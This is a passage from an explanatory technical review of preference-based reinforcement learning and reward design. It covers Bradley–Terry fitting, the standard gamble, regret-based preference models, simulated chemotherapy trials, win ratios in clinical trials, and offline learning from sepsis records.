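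### Why unanimous answers give no finite number

Suppose 100 people compare survival with death, and all 100 prefer survival. Let g be the difference in return between the two. Each answer has probability 1/(1 + exp(−g)), so the total loss that the algorithm tries to minimize is

L(g) = 100 × log(1 + exp(−g))

and its slope is

dL/dg = −100 / (1 + exp(g))

The slope is negative for every value of g, so a larger gap always fits the answers better and the loss has no minimum. The loss is 0.67 at g = 5 and 0.0045 at g = 10, and it approaches zero as g grows. If some people had chosen death by mistake, the estimate of how bad death is would depend on how many did. With one person in 100, the best-fitting gap would have been log(99), or 4.6, and with one in 1,000 it would have been 6.9.

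Designers usually get a finite value by regularization, which means adding a penalty for large numbers. A common penalty is λg²/2, where the designer chooses λ. The best gap is then the one that satisfies

100 / (1 + exp(g)) = λg

Suppose also that 73 of the same 100 people prefer mild toxicity to severe toxicity, and that the same penalty applies to that gap.

| λ | Gap between survival and death | Gap between mild and severe toxicity | Ratio |
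|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 0.95 | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 5.2 | 0.99 | 5.3 |
| 0.01 | 7.2 | 0.99 | 7.3 |

The toxicity gap hardly changes because people's disagreement about it determines its size. The death gap more than doubles, although nobody changed an answer. With λ = 1, asking 1,000 people instead of 100 would also raise the death gap from 3.4 to 5.2, even if they all gave the same answer as before.

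More elaborate methods have the same dependence. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes probabilities drifting to 1 as a common failure of Bradley–Terry reward models and proves that adding a regularizing term keeps the optimum finite, but someone still has to choose the term's strength. The designers of the simulated cancer trial wrote down their −60, so others could dispute it. The strength of a regularizing term has a similar effect but is much harder to notice.

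### Asking about risks

Comparisons can supply the missing number if the options include risks. A doctor might ask a patient to choose between certain severe toxicity and a treatment with no toxicity but a 10% risk of death. If the patient prefers the toxicity, the doctor lowers the risk and asks again, until the patient finds the two equally good. Suppose this happens at 2%. Let recovery without toxicity have a return of 0, severe toxicity −T and death −D. Then

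−T = 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × (−D)

so D = 50T, and death counts as 50 times as bad as severe toxicity. None of the regularized fits came close to that ratio.

Health economists call this procedure the standard gamble. It rests on the theory of utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. They showed that if a person's choices between gambles meet certain conditions, outcomes can be scored so that the person always chooses the gamble with the higher expected score. The choices determine everything about this scale except its zero and its unit. One condition is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C does not prefer C to A. Another implies that a patient would accept a sufficiently small risk of death to avoid toxicity. If a patient refused every such risk, their choices would again set no finite limit on the value of death.

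*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) uses an example to show why ranking outcomes isn't enough. A safe action always returns 0, while a risky action has an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. People will always rank the win first, the safe result second and the loss last. If the win is worth 11, the risky action is better because its expected return is 0.5. If the win is worth 9, that expected return falls to −0.5 and the safe action is better. The ranking is the same in both cases, so even unlimited error-free comparisons between outcomes could not reveal which action to take.

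The gamble is hard to use in practice because small differences in the stated risk change the result greatly. A patient who settles on a 2% risk rates death as 50 times as bad as toxicity, while one who settles on 1% rates it as 100 times as bad, and one who settles on 0.1% as 1,000 times as bad. Researchers can't ask this question with the usual pair of video clips, because each clip shows one outcome and not the risk that preceded it. The person would have to see the probabilities, or perhaps the results for 50 patients at once, one of whom died.

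### Rewards that comparisons cannot tell apart

Skalse and colleagues also asked which differences between rewards would remain undetectable even with unlimited answers that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. If people compare complete trajectories, one such difference is a bonus that is later cancelled by a penalty. A car might gain 5 points for pulling out to overtake and lose 5 for pulling back in. The total for the trip is unchanged, so comparing whole trips cannot reveal the bonus. This ambiguity, known as potential shaping, is harmless because it never changes which policy is best. Comparisons also cannot determine the rewards for situations that never arise in the training environment, which matters when the environment changes. For example, if pedestrians never step into the road in a simulator, comparisons of simulated drives place no limit on the reward for hitting one.

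Comparing short clips of equal length creates a more dangerous ambiguity. Adding the same constant to the reward at every step changes both totals equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Knox and colleagues point out that it can still reverse the goal. A delivery van that loses 1 point per step scores highest by arriving quickly. If 2 points are added to every step, the van gains 1 point per step and scores highest by never arriving. In their experiments, learning from clips failed catastrophically on tasks of variable length unless they corrected for this. Comparing clips of different lengths would in theory remove the ambiguity, but people may find it hard to judge three seconds of driving against ten.

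Comparisons do have a proven advantage over demonstrations. When an action can have several results, a demonstration reveals at most how good the action is on average, while comparisons of the results can reveal the value of each. Suppose that overtaking succeeds 99% of the time and otherwise ends in a crash, and consider two possible rewards:

| | Success | Crash | Average with 1% crashes | Average with 5% crashes |
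|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | 1 | −50 | 0.49 | −1.55 |
| Reward 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.49 | 0.45 |

A driver maximizing either reward would overtake just as readily on a dry road, so demonstrations there can't distinguish the two rewards. If waiting is worth 0, only a driver maximizing the first reward would hold back on a wet road with a 5% crash rate. Skalse and colleagues proved that a reward learned from demonstrations can be almost arbitrary once the probabilities of outcomes change in enough situations. Comparisons avoid this problem if people see crashes as well as successes and their answers reveal how much better one outcome is than another.

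### Judging decisions or adding up rewards

The results so far all assume that people judge a clip by its total reward. Knox and colleagues doubt this. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before an unavoidable crash. In the second clip, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. The first clip contains no penalty and the second contains a small one, so a person who only added up rewards would prefer the first.

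Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by *regret*, or how far the decisions fell short of the best ones available. If chance plays no part, the regret of a clip is

regret = V(start) − (rewards in the clip + V(end))

where V is the highest return still achievable from a situation. Suppose V is 10 for a safe car and −50 for one that is certain to crash, and a scrape costs 1. The first clip starts safe and ends with a certain crash, so its regret is 10 − (0 − 50) = 60. In the second, a scrape is the best the car can do, so V(start) is −1 + 10 = 9 and the regret is 9 − (−1 + 10) = 0. The second clip is better by a wide margin. To get the probability of a preference, Knox and colleagues put the difference in regret into the same S-shaped curve as before.

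If chance does play a part, they compare the expected result of each action with that of the best action, so that luck doesn't count. Buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision even if the ticket wins. As Fürnkranz and colleagues describe, chess annotators already make this distinction. They rate moves separately from positions, and an excellent move may do no more than save a player from immediate defeat.

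To test the idea on people, Knox and colleagues recruited participants online to judge the driving of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each step on the road cost $1 or $2, not counting any coins or roadblocks. Participants learned these amounts, drove the van and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who failed a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

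Regret predicted people's answers better than summed reward, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Neither model predicted individual answers well, since these losses mean that they typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of about 57% and 54%. The difference mattered more for learning a policy. The regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often with about 18 to 90 comparisons, though both models always did with about 180 or more. Even this result overstates how well summed reward works, because the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to help it. Without that batch, it did worse than driving at random.

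Knox and colleagues also proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify the best policies even if people never make errors, while comparisons based on summed reward can't guarantee this. In the example with the safe and risky actions, people judging by regret would prefer the better action whether or not it happened to win. But they would need to know which action is better. The regret model still helped in the delivery task, which was deliberately too hard for participants to work out the best route from most positions, but those participants knew what every event was worth. A doctor comparing two courses of chemotherapy isn't given such values, and a doctor who could recognise the best dose every month would have little need for the algorithm.

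Using the wrong model of how people answer also changes what the machine learns. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines algorithms that assume people judge by summed reward when they actually judge by regret. Such an algorithm fits a measure of how far each action falls short of the best one, then treats that measure as the reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) instead tries to get people to answer the way the algorithm assumes. It notes that summed reward remains attractive because it is simpler to use, since the regret model needs an estimate of the best policy every time the fitted reward changes.

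### How many comparisons are enough

In practice, a learner has a limited number of comparisons. *Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) proves a guarantee for an algorithm called Preference-based Optimistic Planning (PbOP). In each of K rounds, PbOP runs two policies for H steps each and learns only which trajectory the person prefers. It keeps every policy that could still be the best, given the answers so far, and runs the two whose comparison is most uncertain.

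The guarantee needs these assumptions:

- Some policy π* has at least an even chance of winning a comparison against any other policy.
- Every round starts from the same situation, or from a situation drawn at random in the same way.
- The probabilities of events and of people's answers stay fixed, and both belong to known families of formulas that are not too complex.

It does not need the Bradley–Terry model or even a reward, because people may judge a trajectory as a whole. Learning theorists also use the word "regret", but for the total shortfall while the machine is learning. If W(π*, π) is the probability that π* wins a comparison with π, Chen and colleagues define it as

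Reg(K) = Σ [W(π*, πₖ₁) − ½ + W(π*, πₖ₂) − ½]

where the sum runs over the K rounds and πₖ₁ and πₖ₂ are the two policies in round k. A policy as good as π* adds nothing, and one that always loses to it adds ½. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total is no more than

Õ( √(d₁HK log(N₁/δ)) + √(d₂K log(N₂/δ)) )

The first term comes from learning how the world responds to actions, and the second comes from learning what the person prefers. Each d measures how many times a new observation can still differ notably from the learner's prediction, and each N counts how many formulas are needed to approximate the whole family. The symbol Õ omits constants and slowly growing factors.

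Since the total grows with the square root of K, the average shortfall per round shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. If it takes 100 rounds before π* would win an average of only 60% of comparisons against the learner's policies, it takes about 400 to reach 55% and about 10,000 to reach 51%. In the simplest case, where the formulas are weighted sums of known features, the bound is also proportional to the number of features, so doubling them requires about four times as many rounds. Chen and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on this dependence on rounds and features. However, the bound omits constants that would be needed to turn it into a number of patients, and the researchers acknowledge that the algorithm is not computationally efficient.

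The guarantee also counts lost comparisons without weighting them by how much was at stake. A policy that always loses adds ½ per round, whether it loses because its trips take a minute longer or because it kills the patient.

An earlier method, dueling posterior sampling, measures the shortfall in units of return. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, have the algorithm draw two random guesses about the world and the reward, each weighted by its plausibility, and run the best policy for each guess. They assume that rewards add up and that the probability of a preference rises in a straight line with the difference in return. With S states, A actions and T steps in total, the shortfall eventually grows no faster than

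S√(2AT log A)

Suppose a doctor distinguishes 400 combinations of tumour size and toxicity and chooses one of four doses each month for six months. Taken at face value, the formula gives a shortfall larger than the maximum possible until about 250 million monthly doses have been given. In simulations of three small tasks, the algorithm did far better than that and was competitive with a learner that received the true rewards.

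The straight line also gives a different estimate for death. If 100 of 100 people prefer survival, the difference in return is at least ½, the largest difference the line allows. A 73% majority corresponds to a difference of 0.23, so death would be about 2.2 times as bad as severe toxicity. Under the Bradley–Terry curve without regularization, there is no finite limit to how much worse death could be. The two estimates use the same responses and differ only because of the assumed shape of the curve.

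### Assumptions that fail in clinics and on roads

A patient can't take two courses of chemotherapy from the same starting point, and two drives on a real road will meet different traffic. A simulator can start from the same point each time, but then the reward depends on the events the simulator includes.

Preferences may also change over time. A patient who was willing to accept severe toxicity before treatment may feel differently after a month of it. Some comparisons also involve risks to other people. When a passenger compares two ways of passing a cyclist, the risk is mainly to the cyclist.

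A group's preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose one doctor ranks three treatments A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three doctors prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. No single treatment meets Chen and colleagues' condition for a best policy. Choosing among the three at random meets it, because a random choice has an even chance against each treatment, but few patients would accept a treatment chosen at random because their doctors disagreed.

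Serious events are also rare. If one drive in 10,000 ends in a collision, 1,000 comparisons between randomly chosen drives will contain 0.2 collisions on average. Most such datasets would contain none, so the answers would provide no direct evidence of how bad a collision is. A learner could get the missing examples by running more dangerous policies. The regret bounds allow this because they limit the total shortfall without separately limiting deaths or injuries.

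## Simulated cancer trials and the numerical penalty for death

A learner can safely try dangerous treatments only on simulated patients. Papers on preference-based reinforcement learning often name clinical trials as an application, and their usual example is a simulated chemotherapy trial that Yufan Zhao, Michael Kosorok and Donglin Zeng published in 2009. The −60 for a patient's death comes from that trial's reward function.

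### The model and its reward

Zhao (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning Design for Cancer Clinical Trials*, describes each patient with two numbers, the size of the tumour (Y) and toxicity (X), which measures how unwell the patient is. Both start at a random value between 0 and 2, written Y₀ and X₀. Every month for six months, the patient receives a dose D between 0 and 1, where 1 is the highest acceptable dose. A month later the two numbers are

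new Y = Y + 0.15 × max(X, X₀) − 1.2 × (D − 0.5)

new X = X + 0.1 × max(Y, Y₀) + 1.2 × (D − 0.5)

The last term in each line is the effect of the drug, which shrinks the tumour and raises toxicity. The middle terms make the tumour and toxicity worsen each other. If the tumour reaches zero, it never comes back. Zhao did not intend the model to represent any particular cancer.

The risk of death depends on the sum of the two numbers:

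λ = exp(−4 + Y + X), probability of dying that month = 1 − exp(−λ)

The −4 is the value that Fürnkranz and colleagues used when they took up the model in 2012.

Zhao meant the simulation as a rehearsal for a new kind of trial, in which doctors would assign doses at random at every stage and an algorithm would work out which dose suits which patient. In the simulated version, 1,000 patients received random doses. An algorithm called Q-learning then estimated the total future reward for each combination of state and dose, starting with the last month and working backwards. It used these rewards:

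| What happens during the month | Reward |
|---|---|
| The patient dies | −60 |
| Toxicity falls by at least 0.5 | +5 |
| Toxicity rises by at least 0.5 | −5 |
| The month ends with no tumour | +15 |
| The tumour shrinks by at least 0.5 but remains | +5 |
| The tumour grows by at least 0.5 | −5 |

If the patient survives the month, the reward is the sum of the toxicity and tumour rewards, and smaller changes score zero. Zhao describes the 15 points as a bonus for a cure, but under the formula the patient receives them again in every later month without a tumour. A patient whose tumour disappears in the third month and who lives to the end receives 60 points from this bonus, the same number that a death subtracts.

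On 200 new simulated patients, the average chance of surviving six months was 44% under the learned policy, 38% under the best constant dose (0.4), and less than 1% under the maximum dose. Zhao chose a high penalty for death because most late-stage trials judge a treatment mainly by overall survival, which supports a large number but not 60 in particular. Fürnkranz and colleagues objected that the reward needs four thresholds and eight scores, and that people will always argue about such figures in medicine. Zhao also considered the choice of reward crucial and recommended working it out with clinicians.

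### Why one month's dose does not change that month's risk

Suppose a patient starts treatment with a tumour of 1.5 and toxicity of 0.5. After a dose of 0.1, the tumour is

1.5 + 0.15 × 0.5 − 1.2 × (0.1 − 0.5) = 2.055

and toxicity is

0.5 + 0.1 × 1.5 + 1.2 × (0.1 − 0.5) = 0.17

The table gives the results for the four doses that Fürnkranz and colleagues allowed. The risk of death is calculated from the values at the end of the month, as Zhao does.

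| Dose | Tumour | Toxicity | Sum | Risk of death | Zhao's reward if the patient survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.055 | 0.17 | 2.225 | 16% | −5 |
| 0.4 | 1.695 | 0.53 | 2.225 | 16% | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1.335 | 0.89 | 2.225 | 16% | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.975 | 1.25 | 2.225 | 16% | +5 − 5 = 0 |

For any patient whose tumour lasts through the month, the risk of death is the same at every dose. The drug reduces tumour size by exactly as much as it increases toxicity, and the risk depends only on the sum of the two.

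The penalty for death therefore does not affect which dose looks best for that month. Designers could replace −60 with −6,000 and the four doses would stay in the same order. The thresholds do matter, since a dose of 0.1 loses 5 points because the tumour grows by 0.555, while a dose of 0.15 would limit growth to 0.495 and lose none.

Doses affect survival only in later months. Each unit of toxicity adds 0.15 to the next month's sum, compared with 0.1 for each unit of tumour, so heavy dosing does a little harm later. Removing the tumour has a much larger benefit, because the doctor can then almost stop the drug and let toxicity fall without the tumour growing back.

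One simulated patient in Zhao's dissertation starts with a tumour size of 1.05 and toxicity of 0.30. The learned policy gives this patient three strong doses and then very little. The table shows the monthly results of the equations for that plan and for a steady dose of 0.4.

| Month | Learned dose | Tumour | Toxicity | Risk of death | Tumour at steady 0.4 | Toxicity at steady 0.4 | Risk at steady 0.4 |
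|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.01 | 8% | 1.22 | 0.29 | 8% |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 1.40 | 10% | 1.38 | 0.29 | 9% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0 | 2.10 | 14% | 1.55 | 0.30 | 11% |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0 | 1.66 | 9% | 1.71 | 0.34 | 13% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0 | 1.17 | 6% | 1.88 | 0.39 | 16% |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.69 | 4% | 2.06 | 0.46 | 20% |

The patient's chance of surviving all six months is 59% under the learned plan and 43% under the steady dose. The learned plan is more dangerous than the steady dose in the second and third months and much safer after that.

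The model can test whether an algorithm will accept an early risk for a later gain, but not whether it balances a dose's benefit against the danger that the same dose kills the patient that month, although this dilemma usually motivates the example. The model also gives an unusual advantage to algorithms that clear the tumour early, because the simulated cancer can't return as real cancers can.

### Ranking patients without a number for death

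Fürnkranz and colleagues kept the model and replaced the reward with a rule for comparing two simulated patients:

- If one survives and the other dies, the survivor's trajectory is better.
- If both die, the rule leaves them uncompared.
- If both survive, one trajectory is better only if it is at least as good on both the highest toxicity during treatment and the final size of the tumour, and better on one of them. This condition is called Pareto dominance.

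The rule avoids any exchange rate between toxicity and tumour size, but it is often silent. Take the two plans in the last table. If both patients survive, the learned plan has the smaller final tumour (0 against 2.06) and the steady dose has the lower peak toxicity (0.46 against 2.10), so neither is better. Multiplying the chances of survival gives the following shares of pairs:

| Outcome of the pair | Share of pairs | Rule's answer |
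|---|---|---|
| Only the patient on the learned plan survives | 34% | Learned plan |
| Only the patient on the steady dose survives | 18% | Steady dose |
| Both survive | 25% | None |
| Both die | 23% | None |

Nearly half the pairs produce no answer, even though one plan is clearly safer.

The algorithm had to learn which of the four doses to give in each state. Fürnkranz and colleagues simulated 1,000 patients for training. For every two doses in a state, the algorithm ran ten pairs of trajectories, one with each dose, and applied the rule to each pair. It recorded a preference only if one dose won significantly more often, according to a sign test at the 0.1 level. This is hard to achieve with ten pairs, because if the rule can't rank five of them, one dose has to win all of the other five. Comparing the two plans above this way would usually produce no preference, and two single doses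 will normally differ less than two whole plans.

Fürnkranz and colleagues tested the learned policy on 200 new patients. They calculated each patient's chance of survival under six policies and ranked the policies. The learned policy had the best average rank, ahead of four constant doses and random dosing, and the differences were statistically significant. Unlike random dosing, it also achieved a balance between average toxicity and average tumour size that no mixture of the constant doses could match.

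These comparisons show that the algorithm learned something useful from the rule, but not that it learned more than it would have from the −60 penalty for death, because none of the other five policies was learned from rewards. A constant dose can't respond to the patient's condition, and Zhao's policy, trained with the disputed reward, had already beaten constant doses.

### Comparisons against demonstrations and rewards

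Akrour and colleagues used the same model to compare learning from comparisons with learning from a demonstration. In their version, treatment lasted 12 months, the dose could be anything from 0 to 1, and the patient started with a tumour size of 1.3 and no toxicity. The algorithm showed the simulated expert one trajectory at a time, and the expert reported whether it was better than the best one so far.

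Inverse reinforcement learning, which started from an expert's trajectory, found the best policy on its second attempt, while learning from comparisons took about 15. Akrour and colleagues suggest that the demonstration revealed the goal, because a well-treated patient spends most of the year with no tumour and no toxicity. They still counted the result in favour of comparisons, since 15 answers provide only 15 bits of information. Inverse reinforcement learning also needs a good trajectory to copy, and no oncologist can show the best possible treatment for a real patient.

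Akrour and colleagues used a formula as their expert. It preferred the trajectory with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity at the end. This sum is a numerical score that weights tumour size and toxicity equally, although they describe the task as having no reward function.

The first direct test against rewards came from Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2014), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning: evolutionary direct policy search using a preference-based racing algorithm*. Their algorithm creates seven policies at a time, keeps the best three and uses them to create the next seven. To rank two policies, it simulates patients under each and applies the 2012 rule to pairs of them. Policy A beats policy B if

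P(A's patient does better) > P(B's patient does better)

The algorithm keeps simulating until the ranking is sufficiently certain or it reaches a limit. Because preferences between policies can form a cycle, it ranks the policies by how many others each one beats.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues compared this method with a version that ranked policies by average reward, with the 2012 preference algorithm and with SARSA, a standard algorithm that updates its reward estimates as it goes along. Each learner could treat up to 10,000 simulated patients, and the researchers repeated the training 100 times.

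SARSA learned fastest by total reward, and the 2012 algorithm ended up behind the other learners. On survival, the two preference methods led for roughly the first 4,000 training patients. The reward printed in the 2014 paper gives 10 points for a month in which little changes, while Zhao's gives none. The paper also swaps the constants 0.1 and 0.15 in the equations.

Most of the simulated patients died, which starved the preference methods of information. If a share p of patients die, at least p² of the pairs contain two deaths, and the rule can't rank those. With a death rate of 80%, that is 64% of pairs. Busa-Fekete and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which

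λ = exp(−8 + 1.5 × (Y + X))

For the patient in the worked example, this lowers the first month's risk from 16% to about 0.9%. The preference methods now learned faster and kept more patients alive than any other method, although their total reward was no better than that of constant or random dosing.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues concluded that the reward did not express the real objective. This is a reasonable conclusion about the reward they used, since policies that saved the most patients scored no better than random ones. But both preference methods were designed to put survival first, while the reward traded it off against tumour size and toxicity at a fixed rate. A fairer test would include a reward for survival alone.

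### A simulator for cancer and sepsis

In *Treatment Recommendation with Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Kamra and Liu (2021) built a simulator with Zhao's cancer model and a model of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Two policies treat copies of the same simulated patient, and a program compares the results by a goal the designer chose, such as survival. A neural network fits a reward to these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, and both policies learn from that reward.

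With survival as the only goal in the cancer model, the average results over ten training runs were:

| Method | Patients who survived |
|---|---|
| Random doses | 17.8% |
| Rewards in Zhao's style | 18.8% |
| Constant dose of 0.4 | 19.9% |
| The 2012 preference algorithm | 21.8% |
| +1 for survival, −1 for death | 27.0% |
| Best weighted reward found by a search | 29.0% |
| Reward fitted to comparisons | 31.5% |

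The comparisons gave the best result, probably because the reward fitted to them gives the policy some feedback every month, while a written reward of +1 for survival and −1 for death gives none until the end. The difficulty of expressing survival in numbers can't be the reason, because that written reward has the same goal as a rule that prefers survivors, and a perfect learner would do equally well with either. The margin over the best written reward was only 2.5 percentage points, and that reward's results typically varied by more than this between runs. Finding that reward also took a search, whereas the comparisons worked without one and gave steadier results.

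The learning algorithm also matters. Learning from Zhao-style rewards gave slightly worse results than constant dosing in this study, although Zhao's own policy had clearly outperformed constant dosing.

Xu and colleagues at first excluded the pairs that the rule can't rank, as most earlier work had done, which left only about 2,000 of 10,000 pairs in each round of training. The fitted reward then implied false preferences. In one case, it assigned a 75% probability to one of two treatments being preferred, though both had the same outcome. When the researchers instead included the unranked pairs and labeled each side as equally likely to be preferred, survival rose above 30%. Pairs of deaths are therefore useful for training when the algorithm treats them as ties, but it then can't distinguish two equally good outcomes from two that nobody is willing to rank.

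When the goal also included low toxicity and a small tumour, survival stayed about the same, at 31.3%. The final sum of toxicity and tumour size was 0.39, compared with 1.16 for the +1 and −1 reward. This favours comparisons, because the designers could add a second priority without choosing a weight for it.

In the sepsis model, the policy receives 8 of the patient's 19 physiological measurements and chooses between the 5th and 18th hours whether to start a two-hour session of blood purification. Slightly more patients survived when the policy was trained on comparisons than when it was trained on a written reward. When reducing the number of sessions was added as a goal, the two versions of the method used 7% and 15% fewer. A weighted reward reduced the number further, but more patients died.

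### Who made the comparisons

In these experiments, programs made the comparisons instead of doctors or patients. Fürnkranz, Busa-Fekete and their colleagues used the rule about survival, toxicity and tumour size, Akrour and colleagues used a sum, and Xu and colleagues used goals they had programmed in advance. Xu and colleagues present automatic comparison as an advantage because it spares experts from judging thousands of pairs.

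It also limits what the results can show about the original problem. A designer who can program the comparisons has already put the priorities into a formula, even if it contains no −60. The rule ranks the easy pairs, such as survival against death, and leaves the hard ones unranked, such as a smaller tumour against worse toxicity. Doctors would be most useful on the unranked pairs, but these experiments provide no evidence about whether doctors would agree on them or whether one doctor would give the same answer twice.

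Researchers have also avoided the −60 penalty without using comparisons. In follow-up work on lung cancer, Zhao, Kosorok and colleagues used survival time as the reward, which has a natural unit. According to Kosorok's lecture slides (2013), average survival in that simulated trial ranged from 8.9 to 11.3 months on twelve fixed treatment paths and was 17.5 months with the learned rules. This reward needs no penalty for death, but it doesn't measure how patients feel. Yauney and Shah (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Derived Rewards for Chemotherapy and Clinical Trial Dosing Regimen Selection*, derived rewards partly from the doses themselves. In simulated brain tumour trials, their policies shrank tumours while using less of the drugs than the experts' schedules.

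Reinforcement learning for chemotherapy dosing is still tested mostly in simulation. *Reinforcement Learning for Precision Oncology* explains that learning by trial and error on cancer patients would be unethical. Kidane, Motayed and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Chemotherapy Control under Tumor Heterogeneity via Reinforcement Learning*, used a much more detailed tumour model but still tested their policies on 100 virtual patients. Each patient's tumour growth and drug sensitivity were within 10% of the model's standard values, and the policies received the size of every part of the tumour, which no clinic can measure. *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care* states that progress towards clinical use depends on reliable simulators and careful validation.

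### How trials on real patients rank outcomes in pairs

Statisticians separately developed pairwise comparisons for real trials, for a similar reason. Heart trials often count only each patient's first bad event, whether a hospital admission or death. A short admission then counts as much as a death, and a death after an admission does not count at all. Pocock, Ariti and colleagues proposed the *win ratio* in 2012 to rank the events by importance. It compares every treated patient with every patient in the control group, first on death and then, if that doesn't show which patient did better, on the next most important outcome.

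Suppose three patients receive a drug and three receive a placebo. A patient who survives ranks above one who dies, a patient who dies later ranks above one who dies earlier, and a survivor with fewer hospital admissions ranks above one with more.

| | Placebo: alive, 1 admission | Placebo: died in month 3 | Placebo: alive, 2 admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug: alive, no admissions | Win | Win | Win |
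| Drug: alive, 2 admissions | Loss | Win | Tie |
| Drug: died in month 5 | Loss | Win | Loss |

The drug has five wins and three losses, so its win ratio is 5/3, or 1.67. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Busa-Fekete and colleagues' test of whether one policy beats another is equivalent to checking whether its win ratio is above 1. However, their rule for simulated patients would not have compared the two deaths, whereas under the rule used here, living two months longer counts in a patient's favor.

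Evans, Rubin and colleagues proposed *desirability of outcome ranking* in 2015 for trials of antibiotics. The method starts with an ordered list of overall outcomes, which might run from recovery without side effects down to death. It then calculates the probability that a randomly chosen treated patient does better than a randomly chosen control patient, counting ties as half. In the example, this probability is (5 + 0.5)/9, or 0.61, where 0.5 would mean no difference.

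The EMPULSE trial (Voors, Angermann and colleagues, 2022) used the win ratio to test the drug empagliflozin on 530 people in hospital with acute heart failure. It compared pairs of patients over 90 days, first on death, then on the number of heart failure events, the time to the first event, and finally a symptom questionnaire. Patients on the drug won 53.9% of the pairs and lost 39.7%, which gives a win ratio of 1.36.

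The questionnaire decided nearly two-thirds of those pairs and death only about one in nine. A common criticism of the method is that a less important outcome can determine most of the result if the most important one is rare, even though the most important one comes first in the order.

In an extreme case, the method can favour the deadlier treatment even though every comparison puts survival first. Suppose 2% of patients die on treatment A and 10% die on treatment B, but survivors always feel better on B. A wins only when its patient survives and B's dies, which happens in 0.98 × 0.10 = 9.8% of pairs. B wins 90% of pairs, almost all of them because both patients survived and B's felt better. A policy that learns from such comparisons could also favour B. This didn't happen in the cancer simulations, where deaths were common and the rule seldom ranked two survivors.

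The win ratio also leaves out ties. Five wins and three losses give a ratio of 1.67 whether there are nine pairs or a thousand, even though the treatment made no difference in more than 99% of the thousand pairs.

Evans and colleagues suggested that when two antibiotic patients have equally good outcomes, the one on the shorter course should rank higher, to discourage overuse. Phillips, Morris and Walker warned in 2016 that this could make an inferior treatment look superior. If a short course cures 80% of patients and a long one cures 90%, and each patient on one is compared with each patient on the other, the short course wins when both patients recover (72% of pairs), when neither does (2%) and when only the short-course patient does (8%). It therefore wins 82% of pairs despite curing fewer patients. Readers can see that the winning treatment cured fewer patients only if the trial also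 reports each outcome separately, as EMPULSE did with its 11 deaths on the drug and 22 on placebo.

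## Rewards learned from hospital records and patient questionnaires

Hospital records show only one course of treatment for each patient, chosen by a doctor, whereas a simulator can give different doses to copies of the same patient. An algorithm that learns from records can't try a new treatment to see what happens. Learning under this restriction is called *offline* reinforcement learning. Researchers also have to judge the finished policy using records of patients whose doctors, not the policy, chose the treatment.

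### Judging a policy from other doctors' decisions

Suppose doctors gave 200 patients either a high or a low dose of a drug, with these results:

| | High dose | Low dose |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 80 treated, 40 died (50%) | 20 treated, 12 died (60%) |
| Mildly ill | 20 treated, 1 died (5%) | 80 treated, 8 died (10%) |
| All patients | 100 treated, 41 died (41%) | 100 treated, 20 died (20%) |

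The high dose had the lower death rate in both groups. It looks twice as deadly overall because doctors gave it mostly to patients who were already more likely to die.

Researchers can correct for this by counting some patients more heavily than others, a method called importance sampling. A patient's weight is the probability that the new policy would give the treatment they received, divided by the probability that the doctors would. For a policy of always giving the high dose, each severely ill patient who got it counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 patients, and each mildly ill one counts as 1/0.2 = 5. The estimate is then

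40 × 1.25 + 1 × 5 = 55 deaths among 200 patients, or 27.5%

The same calculation for the low dose gives 12 × 5 + 8 × 1.25 = 70 deaths, or 35%, so the high dose has the lower estimated death rate. The correction works only if the records show how ill each patient was. Its result can also depend heavily on a few patients. One more death among the mildly ill patients on the high dose would have raised that dose's estimate from 27.5% to 30%.

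When a policy makes many decisions in a row, the weights multiply, and very few patients received the treatment it recommends at every step. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, trained policies on the records of 7,501 patients with sepsis. Among survivors, their best policy chose the same treatment as the doctors at 28% of hourly steps. If each match were independent of the last, about one patient in 2,000 would have received the recommended treatment for six hours in a row, or around four people in the study.

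Published estimates of lives saved are calculated from records. Liu, See and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, reviewed 21 studies of intensive care. In one, researchers estimated that keeping blood glucose within the recommended range would cut deaths within 90 days from 31% to 24.7%. They got this figure by simulating new trajectories from patterns in the records.

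### How the reward changes sepsis treatment

Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and they keep adjusting both. Researchers commonly divide each treatment into five levels, which gives 25 choices at every step.

The simplest reward counts only survival. The glucose study that Liu and colleagues describe gave 100 points if a patient was alive after 90 days and subtracted 100 otherwise, while a study of prescriptions used 15 points and counted survival to discharge. When only survival is rewarded, rewards of 100 and 15 points lead to the same best policy. The size matters once designers also reward something else, such as a lower organ failure score, because it determines how much survival counts relative to the other reward.

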